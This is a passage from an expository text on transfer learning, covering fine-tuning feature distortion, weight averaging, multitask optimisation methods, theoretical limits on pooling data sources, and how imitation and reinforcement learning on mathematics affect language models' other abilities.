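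Much of the remaining benefit came from the scale of the pretrained weights, not from ImageNet features. Raghu and colleagues gave each layer random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones, which destroys the features but keeps the scale. With 10,000 images this network scored 94.4%, so scale alone provided about three-quarters of the gain from pretraining. Feature reuse was mostly limited to the lowest layers, which agrees with the results of Yosinski and colleagues.

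On chest X-rays, the effect of pretraining depended on the diagnosis. It slightly lowered most scores for consolidation, a sign of pneumonia, but raised the smallest network's score for edema (fluid in the lungs) from 84.9% to 89.8%. The paper's conclusion that transfer offers little benefit therefore does not always hold for small networks.

Other studies narrow the conclusion further. *HistoTransfer* (2021) describes a chest X-ray study in which ImageNet pretraining helped significantly, but a network's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict its accuracy on the medical task. *Transfer Learning for Retinal Vascular Disease Detection* (2022) describes experiments with up to 300 million pretraining images and networks of up to 380 million weights, in which larger datasets and networks were key to benefiting from pretraining on natural images.

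More pretraining on the same data is not always better. *Enhancing pretraining efficiency for medical image segmentation via transferability metrics* (2024) studied networks that outline structures in medical images. One version of its method shortened ImageNet pretraining by a factor of 2 to 300, and expected performance was slightly better than with full pretraining.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

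Fine-tuning can damage pretrained features for inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, even when those features suit the new task. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

The network computes a feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight, v. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the correct output for the new task is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so v = 2 would give the right answer for every input without any change to b₁ or b₂. But x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data.

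The new last layer starts at v = 0, so the errors are large at first. With squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

- error × feature, for v;
- error × v × x₁, for b₁;
- error × v × x₂, for b₂.

The last of these is always zero, so b₂ stays at 1. But b₁ grows along with v, and with very small steps b₁² − v² stays at 1. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60.

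| Method | Final function | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Train only the last layer | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Train everything | 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ | 2 | 1.25 |

Full fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly but gives the wrong output for the other input. Changing b₁ produced part of the fit that should have come from v, so v ended up too small for the feature that had not changed. Stopping early would not help, because v never gets closer to 2 than 1.25. Starting the last layer from random weights usually causes the same problem.

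Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on the source because it can change the features to fit the data. They then compared the methods on deep networks, training on six datasets and evaluating on ten test sets with distribution shifts.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
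|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was on average 2.2 points more accurate in distribution than training only a new last layer, but 6.9 points less accurate out of distribution. The loss was largest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and training only a new last layer scored 79.7%. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, which differs little from the original, full fine-tuning was better by almost 10 points.

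The linear theory describes deep networks only roughly. In the example, the feature did not change at all in the direction missing from the training data. Kumar and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed a real network's features on pictures of animals. The average change was 0.0188 for in-distribution pictures and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution pictures. The change was smaller out of distribution, as the theory predicts, but only slightly.

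### Training the last layer first, and averaging weights

Training the last layer first removes the large initial errors. In the example, v reaches 2 while the feature is still intact, which brings the error to zero, so training the whole network afterwards changes nothing. In the animal experiment, this order reduced the change in features by about 94%. It also achieved the best accuracy, or tied for it, on nearly every dataset, with about the same amount of computation. The main exception was in-distribution accuracy on satellite images, where it reached 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

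CLIP can classify pictures before any fine-tuning, so a developer can also combine the original model with the fine-tuned one to try to reduce the accuracy lost under distribution shift. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning one CLIP model on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 63.4% to 75.9%, but lowered its average accuracy on shifted test sets from 48.7% to 44.2%.

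Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the two models weight by weight:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights.

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) if nothing is known about the shift. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives one that is no better than random, because their internal features don't correspond. Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from the original weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two models.

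The averaged model was 4 to 6 points more accurate than earlier methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and 1.6 points more accurate on ImageNet itself. On six other shifts, it beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on the data used for fine-tuning. Averaging also makes the choice of training settings matter less. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in these settings strongly affected accuracy under shift, and that accuracy on the fine-tuning task did not indicate which settings were best.

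Distorted features cannot be the only reason that fine-tuned models become less robust. When developers trained only a new last layer on a large CLIP model, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but its average accuracy under distribution shift fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. The features were frozen, so the new last layer must have weighted them to suit ImageNet better than the other test sets, as in the networks that relied on the background in Waterbirds.

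Small corrections on top of frozen features can also improve accuracy on groups that a network classifies poorly. A 2026 method by Gourabathina and colleagues gives more weight to examples where the network gives the correct label a low probability. It finds the few directions in which the features of those examples vary most, and learns a correction to the class scores using only those directions.

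Without using any group labels, the method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. On records from intensive-care patients, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%. These results fit the earlier ones from retraining the last layer on Waterbirds, but they don't test transfer to a new task.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on an earlier task after a network trains on a new one. Forgetting and feature distortion both happen because training changes weights that other inputs or tasks depend on, and the new loss does not penalise the damage. The difference is that researchers test for forgetting on the old task and for distortion on unfamiliar inputs in the new task.

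In the two-input example, the two problems affect different inputs. Suppose the old task's correct output was x₁ + x₂, and the developer kept its last layer, which has a weight of 1. After full fine-tuning, this layer receives the feature 1.60x₁ + x₂. Its output is now wrong for inputs like the fine-tuning data, because the feature changed for those inputs, but is still correct when only x₂ is present. The new last layer gives the correct output for the fine-tuning data but the wrong output when only x₂ is present.

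Forgetting and failure under distribution shift can also occur together. A CLIP model that recognises fewer sketches after fine-tuning on photographs has lost an earlier ability and also makes errors on inputs unlike its new training data.

Freezing the pretrained layers and keeping the old last layer completely prevents forgetting, but the features then cannot adapt to the new task. With low-rank adaptation, a developer can subtract the added update BA to recover the original network exactly, but the network may do worse on the old task while BA is in place.

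## One model for many tasks, and when tasks harm each other

A network that learns tasks one after another can forget the earlier ones. Multitask learning trains one network on all the tasks at once, so every task's errors keep influencing the weights. Crawshaw's *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists better use of data, less overfitting and faster learning among the method's advantages, but adds that choosing which tasks to train together is difficult.

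### A shared encoder with one output layer per task

The usual design goes back to Caruana's 1997 paper *Multitask Learning*. All the tasks share an encoder, which turns the input into a representation, and each task has its own output layer, or head. Suppose a plant wants to know from each vibration record whether the machine is faulty, which part is failing and how many days the machine has left. The encoder computes its features once, and three heads produce the three answers. Training minimises

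w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃,

where each L is the average loss on one task and each w is a weight that the developer chooses. A head learns only from its own task's loss, while the encoder learns from all three. The records don't need to have every label, because a missing label simply adds nothing to the loss.

If only 500 records are labeled with the failing part but 10,000 are labeled as faulty or not, the larger set can teach the encoder features that both tasks need. A second task can also make a shortcut less useful, unless the shortcut also works for that task. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, for example, the hospital an image came from worked as a shortcut for several diagnoses.

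Extra tasks can use information that is unavailable when the model is used. Caruana trained a network to estimate the risk to pneumonia patients from information known at admission, with later laboratory results as extra outputs. Those results came too late to be inputs, but learning to predict them still influenced what the encoder learned.

### How tasks harm each other

Negative transfer occurs when training on another task makes a network worse at the task of interest than a network trained on that task alone. It has several causes, which need different remedies.

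- The gradients conflict. One task would increase a weight in the encoder and another would decrease it, so the two changes partly cancel.
- The losses or datasets differ greatly in size. Measuring a machine's remaining life in hours instead of days multiplies the squared error by 24² = 576, although the predictions are equally good. The encoder then learns mostly from that task unless the developer lowers its weight. A task with far more examples can dominate in the same way.
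- The encoder is too small to represent what all the tasks need. A larger network would help.
- The tasks need different features. Recognising which machine made a recording requires features that differ between machines, while a fault detector for new machines should ignore those differences. Giving each task some layers of its own may help more than changing the weights.

The causes also overlap. For example, two tasks that compete for space in a small encoder will often have conflicting gradients.

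### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

PCGrad (2020) changes the gradients directly to remove conflicts between them. The argument behind it, as Kurin, De Palma and colleagues summarise it in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), is that training slows severely when gradients both conflict and differ greatly in size where the loss surface is sharply curved.

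Suppose two tasks share an encoder with two weights. The change that lowers task 1's loss fastest is g₁ = (1, 0), and for task 2 it is g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, and because it is negative, the two directions conflict. Ordinary training adds them and moves in the direction (0, 1), which does nothing for task 1. PCGrad instead removes the part of each direction that conflicts with the other before adding them.

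1. It subtracts from g₁ the part that lies along g₂. This gives (1, 0) − (−1/2)(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), where 2 is the squared length of g₂.
2. It subtracts from the original g₂ the part that lies along g₁, which gives (−1, 1) − (−1)(1, 0) = (0, 1).
3. It adds the results and moves in the direction (0.5, 1.5).

With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the subtraction for every conflicting pair, in random order. Another method, MGDA, uses the shortest weighted average of the task directions as its step. The table shows how fast each task's loss falls for a small step, measured as the dot product of the step and the task's own direction.

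| Method | Step | Task 1 improves by | Task 2 improves by | Equivalent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 and 1.5 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

The last column shows that a weighted sum could have produced each of these steps. For example, 2g₁ + 1.5g₂ = (0.5, 1.5). Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad always reweights the tasks at each step. It could therefore beat fixed weights only if the best weights change during training, or if nobody finds good fixed ones.

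PCGrad can also stop too early. If the task gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 0), they point in opposite directions, so the subtraction leaves nothing of either and the encoder stops changing. A plain sum would give the gradient (−1, 0), and a step based on it would lower the total loss but raise task 1's loss.

### Balancing the losses

Loss balancing adjusts the weights w during training, usually from the size of the losses. One such method, part of a system called IMTL, learns a number s for each task and minimises

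Σ (e^s × L − s).

For a fixed loss L, the best s makes e^s equal to 1/L, so every weighted loss equals 1. Substituting this value leaves 1 + ln L for each task, so the method in effect minimises the sum of the logarithms of the losses. Changing units from hours to days then only adds a constant, which doesn't affect training.

GradNorm instead adjusts the weights so that no task's gradient is much larger than the others. Neither approach removes conflicts between gradient directions, and a task the developer cares little about may still get equal influence. Many methods also need a separate gradient for every task. *LDC-MTL* (2025) notes that computing and storing all of these gradients takes a lot of time and memory at large scale, but also that fixed weights can let one task dominate.

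### Comparisons with well-tuned fixed weights

In 2022, two studies gave evidence that the special methods may not improve on ordinary training. Kurin and colleagues compared several of them with the plain sum of the losses, using the same networks and careful regularisation for every method. The tests covered pairs of overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of faces in CelebA, street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset, and sets of 10 and 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. No method consistently beat the plain sum, even on Cityscapes, where one task's loss was about ten times the other's.

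The special methods were also slower. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on CelebA. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods looked better in earlier papers because they reduce overfitting. On CelebA without other regularisation, these methods overfitted later than the plain sum, but stopping training on the plain sum earlier gave similar accuracy. GradDrop, one of these methods, randomly masks parts of gradients that disagree in sign. Masking parts of gradients regardless of sign worked almost as well, which is evidence that GradDrop does not succeed by reducing conflict.

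Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the fixed task weights too. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results formed a curve along which higher accuracy in one language meant lower accuracy in the other. Every multi-task optimization method produced a result on this curve that some fixed share could match. In most runs, the methods' weights barely changed during training.

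For French and Romanian there was no such trade-off on new sentences, probably because Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, while French had 41 million. A fixed split of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages. The special methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did clearly worse.

Xin and colleagues also show that comparisons can mislead when papers try only three learning rates, as they often do. Shifting that coarse grid slightly changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, so repeating runs with different seeds can make an accidental advantage look reliable. They suggest spending the extra computation that methods such as MGDA need on a larger network instead. A 187-million-weight network trained slightly faster than a 120-million-weight network did with MGDA, and it translated better in both directions.

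The case for fixed weights has a theoretical gap. If every loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, some set of fixed weights reaches any point on the trade-off curve, but the losses of deep networks are not convex. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two tasks. None is better than another on both tasks, but minimizing a weighted average of the losses never selects the balanced model. Its average is always 0.6, while the better of the other two averages at most 0.5. *SIMS* (2026) is part of a line of work that combines losses in other ways to reach points like the balanced one. Xin and colleagues found no sign that this gap mattered in their translation tests.

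Later replies concern practicality more than accuracy. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) retrained models with the weights fixed at the values that specialized methods had settled on. The results were competitive, but on a dataset of molecules, one set of weights gave very unstable results at the learning rate that had been best for the original method. *AutoScale* (2025) notes that fixed weights can work well but that finding them takes several training runs, which can use more compute than running a specialized method once. It proposes a way to find them within a single run.

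### Joint training on the properties of alloys

Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, reports a case where joint training harmed performance. The data contained 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 of hardness, and 840 labels for whether an alloy forms an amorphous (glass-like) structure. The three sets mostly covered different alloys. Kang trained a separate network for each property, a network with a shared encoder, and one that also learned links between the tasks.

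| Measure | Separate networks | Shared encoder | Shared encoder with learned links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistivity, R² | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| Hardness, R² | 0.832 | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Amorphous alloys found (recall) | 61.7% | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| Amorphous alloys, AUROC | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.912 |

The jointly trained networks identified more of the amorphous alloys, but their AUROC was slightly lower. They were therefore no better at ranking alloys, and may just have classified more of them as amorphous. Lowering the separately trained network's classification threshold might have had the same effect.

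Kang then retrained the shared encoder with fewer resistivity measurements.

| Resistivity measurements | Hardness, R² |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

This is good evidence that the imbalance caused most of the harm to hardness. Giving hardness 65 times the weight had not fixed it. With 32 records in each training batch and random mixing, about 62% of batches would contain no hardness record. In the rest, one or two records would cause a very large change to the encoder.

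It is less clear whether joint training ever improved hardness predictions. The jointly trained network's score of 0.866 beat that of the separate network in the main comparison, but another network trained on hardness alone reached 0.868 in a later test.

The evidence for conflicting gradients is mixed. With milder task weights, PCGrad raised the score for hardness from 0.761 to 0.855 and lowered the score for resistivity from 0.874 to 0.852. Kang takes this as confirmation that the gradients conflicted, but the measured gradients were almost exactly perpendicular on average. They may have conflicted at some steps and agreed at others, or PCGrad may have helped by reweighting the tasks or reducing overfitting. Kang also cites a study of superalloys in which joint training on six properties that were more closely related gave large gains, so the result does not rule out multitask learning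 for alloys in general.

### Choosing which tasks share a network

A developer can divide tasks into groups and train one network per group, a compromise between one network for all tasks and a separate network for each. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley and colleagues measured how well vision tasks did when trained together, then assigned them to a few networks within a fixed computing budget. Many tasks that seemed related did worse when trained together. Testing every group quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, because five tasks have 31 possible groups and 20 tasks have more than a million.

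Grouping also needs enough data to measure which tasks help each other. In *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026) study whether about 50,000 chemical compounds act on 244 proteins, with one task per protein and known results for fewer than 2% of the possible compound-protein pairs. They report that both gradient methods and task grouping work poorly on such data.

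They propose measuring transfer by adding examples. In one version, performance on a task follows

c − e^(b − a₁n₁ − a₂n₂),

where n₁ counts the task's own examples and n₂ those of all other tasks. The ratio a₂/a₁ gives the number of the task's own examples that one example from elsewhere is worth. If it is 0.01, then 10,000 examples from other tasks help as much as 100 of the task's own. A negative ratio would mean that they do harm. The value of c, the limit that performance approaches, can also differ between joint and separate training.

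### Limited capacity and overlapping labels

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives a limit that no training method can avoid. Let C be the amount of information about the input that the shared representation can carry. Then

total information about all the labels, added up task by task ≤ C + R,

where R measures how much the labels overlap. It is the sum of the information in each label minus the information in all of them together.

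Consider a representation that can carry only one bit and is used for two yes-or-no tasks. Each task's answers are equally likely, so each label contains one bit. If the labels are independent, R is zero and the representation can determine one label but not both. If the labels always agree, R is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the limit on total information across the tasks is two bits, and the same bit determines both labels. With many independent tasks and a fixed capacity C, the average information per task cannot exceed C divided by the number of tasks.

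Khan also derives when a separate representation for each group of tasks should do better than one shared by all tasks. Splitting the tasks loses any overlap between labels in different groups, but it helps if the group representations leave less of the relation between labels unexplained than a shared representation does. Separate representations do better when this gain exceeds the loss.

To test the theory, Khan fine-tuned a frozen BERT with low-rank adaptation. One version used a single set of added weights for all tasks, and the other used a separate set for each group of tasks with similar gradients. Both versions had the same total rank. The table gives the average AUROC for recognising 12 emotions in text.

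| Total rank | One shared set | Grouped sets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

On eight more varied language tasks, grouping raised the average score only from 0.712 to 0.723 at rank 8. At rank 32, a separate set for each task scored highest, at 0.727.

These gains probably do not come from capacity alone. If the shared set had been too small, raising its rank should have helped, but at rank 32 it did worse than at rank 8, and worse than groups with a quarter of the total rank. Training difficulties are a more likely explanation. Capacity is certainly limited, but a large encoder may have far more than its labels require, and negative transfer can occur well below the limit.

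### Robots with different bodies

A single policy trained for several robots must account for differences in their bodies. Two arms of different lengths, for example, need different joint movements to reach the same cup. If the policy's input doesn't identify the arm, the same picture requires two different outputs, which is a concept shift between robots. The developer can identify the robot in the input, give each robot its own output layer, or train the policy to predict the gripper's movement and have each robot's controller compute the joint angles.

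The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) pooled recordings from 22 robots and trained a policy called RT-1-X on the mixture. On robots with little data of their own, RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods their laboratories had developed for them. On robots with large datasets, it did worse than a policy of the same design trained on each robot's data alone. RT-2-X, a much larger policy, did not have this disadvantage.

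This pattern suggests that the smaller policy lacked capacity, although RT-2-X had also learned from web images and text, so size was not the only difference. The gains on small datasets are also hard to attribute to a single cause, because the laboratories' own methods often used other network designs. Kurin and colleagues used the same simulated arm for all their robot tasks, so their results show little about transfer between different robot bodies.

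### The transfer exponent

All these methods would be easier to use if developers could tell from the data which tasks will help. Statistical theory shows that this is sometimes impossible, even in a setting that looks ideal for sharing data because the same classifier is best for every task. For example, each source might be a plant with its own labelled records, and the target another plant.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, measure how useful a source is by its transfer exponent, ρ. A classifier's excess error is its error minus that of the best classifier in the class. A source has transfer exponent ρ if, for every classifier in the class,

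excess error on the target ≤ C × (excess error on the source)^(1/ρ),

where C is a constant. Ignoring the constant, an excess error of 1% on the source guarantees at most 1% on the target if ρ = 1, 10% if ρ = 2 and 22% if ρ = 3. An infinite exponent guarantees nothing.

Suppose a detector flags every record whose vibration level exceeds a threshold, on a scale where the correct threshold is 0. At the target plant, the levels of faulty records are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At the source plant, fewer faulty records have levels near 0, and the share below τ is τ². Healthy records have the same distribution at both plants. A threshold of 0.1 then misses 10% of the target's faulty records but only 1% of the source's, so ρ = 2. Since n source records are roughly as useful as n^(1/ρ) target records, 10,000 source records are about as useful as 100 target records.

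Transfer in the other direction is easier. A threshold that misses 10% of faulty records at the target plant misses only 1% at the source plant, so the exponent is 1. The distance in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect this difference.

### When more data raises the guaranteed error

How fast the excess error can fall also depends on label noise, which the theory describes with a number β between 0 and 1. With m examples from the target, the best guarantee is proportional to m^(−1/(2−β)). That rate is 1/m when β = 1 (low noise) and 1/√m when β = 0 (any noise allowed).

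For several sources, Hanneke and Kpotufe show that the best strategy is to rank them by transfer exponent and pool the data from the most relevant ones. If these contain m examples and have an average exponent of r, the guarantee is proportional to

m^(−1/((2−β)r)).

Suppose β = 0 and there are 1,000 sources with 100 examples each. 100 of the sources have an exponent of 1, and the other 900 have an exponent of 2. Ignoring constants, pooling only the 100 sources with exponent 1 gives a guarantee of 10,000^(−1/2), or 1%. Pooling all 1,000 gives ten times as much data, but it raises the average exponent to 1.9, and the guarantee worsens to 100,000^(−1/3.8), or about 5%.

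A developer who knows the ranking has to consider only as many cut-off points as there are datasets. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that needs only the ranking, not the exponents or the noise, to come close to the best guarantee. An approximate ranking can be enough.

### Why the samples cannot reveal the good sources

Without the ranking, no method can always do as well, because a large collection of unreliable datasets will contain many that look reliable by chance.

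Suppose the only open question is whether a certain rattle means a fault. Twenty reliable plants each supply five records with the rattle, all correctly labelled. Another 32,000 plants each supply five records with labels as random as coin tosses. In about 1,000 of these plants, all five labels will be "faulty", and in about 1,000 others, all five will be "healthy". These two counts typically differ by about 45 by chance, so the effect of the 20 reliable plants can't be detected from the counts. But anyone who knew that a particular plant was reliable could get the answer from its records.

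With ten records per plant, only about 31 unreliable plants would agree on each answer by chance, so the 20 reliable ones would usually stand out. It would take about a million plants to make the reliable ones hard to identify again. Each extra record per plant doubles that number, so the number of sources needed grows exponentially with the size of each dataset.

In the theorem, even the unreliable labels are right very slightly more often than wrong, so the same classifier is best for every source. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that for any β below 1 and enough sources, no method that uses only the samples can guarantee a better rate than the target's own examples provide. A method that is also given the ranking can bring the error as close to zero as desired.

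Their proof works only if each source has fewer than 2/β − 1 examples. For β = 0.5, that means at most two. More data per source might therefore have solved the problem, but Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that it does not. For datasets of any size n and β between 0 and 1, they construct a failure if the number of sources is at least

n^(nβ/(1−β)).

For β = 0.5 this is nⁿ, or 3,125 sources with five examples each and 10 billion sources with ten each.

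In the theorem's construction, some sources are slightly less noisy than the others, and the target resembles these cleaner sources. Without target data or information about which sources are cleaner, a method has an error of at least order (n√N)^(−1/(2−β)), where N is the number of sources. A method given that information can do better. Sharing data still helps without it, since the error falls as sources are added, but the samples alone cannot always deliver the full benefit.

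Pooling all the data is nearly the best uninformed method for this problem, but not for all problems. In another of the paper's examples, one source is informative and the labels in all the others are assigned by coin toss. Pooling fails if there are many sources, but a method that first uses each dataset to rule out classifiers succeeds.

### Fewer tasks, outside knowledge and shared features

These are worst-case results, and Hanneke and Xu consider so many tasks unlikely in practice. If the number of sources grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n, pooling comes close to the best possible guarantee. Nobody yet knows what happens at growth rates between that and exponential. Pooling is also nearly optimal when label noise is low, and it works reasonably well when a fixed share of the data comes from good sources.

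An engineer can often rank plants roughly by relevance, because plants with the same pump model and sensor are probably more relevant than plants that share neither.

Other theorems give positive results by assuming more about how the tasks are related. The tasks can have different best classifiers, as long as those classifiers all use the same small set of features. Suppose each record has d = 1,000 measurements and every task depends on k = 5 weighted combinations of them. Learning 200 linear tasks separately requires 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 weights. Learning them together requires 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 weights for the shared features and 200 × 5 = 1,000 for the task-specific heads, or 6,000 in total.

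Du and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, show what this saves on a new task. With T earlier tasks of n examples each and m examples of the new task, the error is at most of order

dk/(nT) + k/m,

compared with d/m for learning the new task alone. The first term shrinks as either the number of tasks or the size of their datasets grows. In the example, once the earlier tasks have fixed the features, the new task has five weights left to learn instead of 1,000.

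The earlier tasks must be varied enough to reveal all the shared features. If none of the 200 tasks uses one of the five combinations, a model cannot identify it from their data, and the other four will be of little help on a new task that depends on it.

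## Transfer between tasks in language models

An engineer who reuses a fault detector wants to know whether its features will help with one new task. A large language model can already do thousands of tasks, including translation and programming, before its developer trains it further. Further training on one kind of problem can improve the model's other abilities, leave them unchanged or harm them.

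Developers call this later stage post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. The developer collects questions with written solutions, often from a stronger model, and trains the model to predict each solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss for a solution is

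−Σ log p(next token | question and earlier tokens),

so the model has to match the teacher's wording as well as its reasoning.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for each. For mathematics, the reward can be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO is a common version of this method.

1. The model writes several solutions to one problem. Suppose it writes four, and one is correct.
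2. The method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The correct solution gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
3. It changes the weights so that the tokens of the correct solution become more probable and those of the wrong solutions less probable.

If all four solutions are correct, or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

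### Training only on mathematics

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. It measured transfer by dividing each model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher ratios than models trained by imitation, many of which got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or design did.

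Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, by both methods on the same mathematics problems. For imitation, they had a larger Qwen model write long solutions and kept the ones with correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond: science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
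| LiveCodeBench: programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench: planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA: health care | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA: questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval: following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval: spotting false answers | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

On the last four tests, which need little reasoning, the average fell from 45.7 to 21.1 with imitation and rose to 53.2 with reinforcement learning.

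The planning score probably exaggerates the transfer to other kinds of reasoning. A later study measured the same untrained model at 54.3 on the planning test instead of 10.7, so much of the apparent gain may come from how the researchers ran the test. The average score on the other three reasoning tests was 36.6 before training, 37.5 after imitation and 46.2 after reinforcement learning.

Some of the losses also look like failures to answer in the required form. HaluEval requires a "yes" or "no" answer, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model usually gave neither answer. This makes it useless for the task, but it may still be able to recognise a false statement.

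Huan and colleagues attribute the losses to drift in the model's internal features and outputs, which they say is greater under imitation than under reinforcement learning. Their measure of feature drift supports this for mathematics, where it was 19.2 for imitation and 8.5 for reinforcement learning. On tests that need little reasoning, it was almost the same for both (38.2 and 36.9), although the test scores were far apart. Imitating solutions written without extended reasoning caused much more drift (113.7) but a smaller loss, with an average score of 29.0. The outputs support the explanation better, because reinforcement learning changed token probabilities much less than imitation did.

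### Forgetting after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics problems from the earlier study. The table shows the score changes, in points, on nine of their 18 tests.

| Test | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Gemma, reinforcement learning | Qwen, imitation | Gemma, imitation |
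|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: competition mathematics | +18.8 | +2.5 | +48.7 | +5.5 |
| CodeContests: programming | +2.6 | −3.4 | −9.1 | −17.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 | −5.3 |
| ACPBench | +11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 | −19.7 |
| ToolUse: calling software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 | −26.8 | −34.0 |
| CoQA | +41.8 | +26.3 | −10.2 | −50.7 |
| MC-TACO | +13.5 | −8.4 | +16.7 | −9.1 |
| IFEval | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 | −45.4 |
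| HaluEval | −6.7 | −1.0 | −35.8 | −61.2 |

After reinforcement learning on the same problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, though a few of those changes were under one point. Qwen also got worse at following instructions and spotting false answers, both of which had improved in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Cheng and colleagues' model gained less in mathematics, so heavier training is unlikely to explain the extra forgetting, and other differences in training or testing must matter.

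Imitation still did more damage. Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 tests and Gemma on all of them. The teacher was a Qwen model, so its solutions were probably closer to what the Qwen student would have written. But imitation also gave Qwen by far its largest gains on competition mathematics and science.

One of the tool-use errors shows how a habit that is useful in one task can cause errors in another. When asked for facts about axolotls, the original Qwen model made one correct tool call and stopped. After mathematics training, it made the same call but kept writing, simulating further steps of the exchange and repeating the call, so its response was marked wrong.

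### How training changes the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with a simplified model in which a language model answers a question by picking a strategy and then carrying it out.

1. Before training, each strategy has some probability for each question.
2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes the strategies that reach correct answers there more probable.
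3. This preference carries over to other questions to the extent that the model represents them with similar features.
4. On a new task, the favoured strategies displace the others. Accuracy rises if they work there and falls if they don't.

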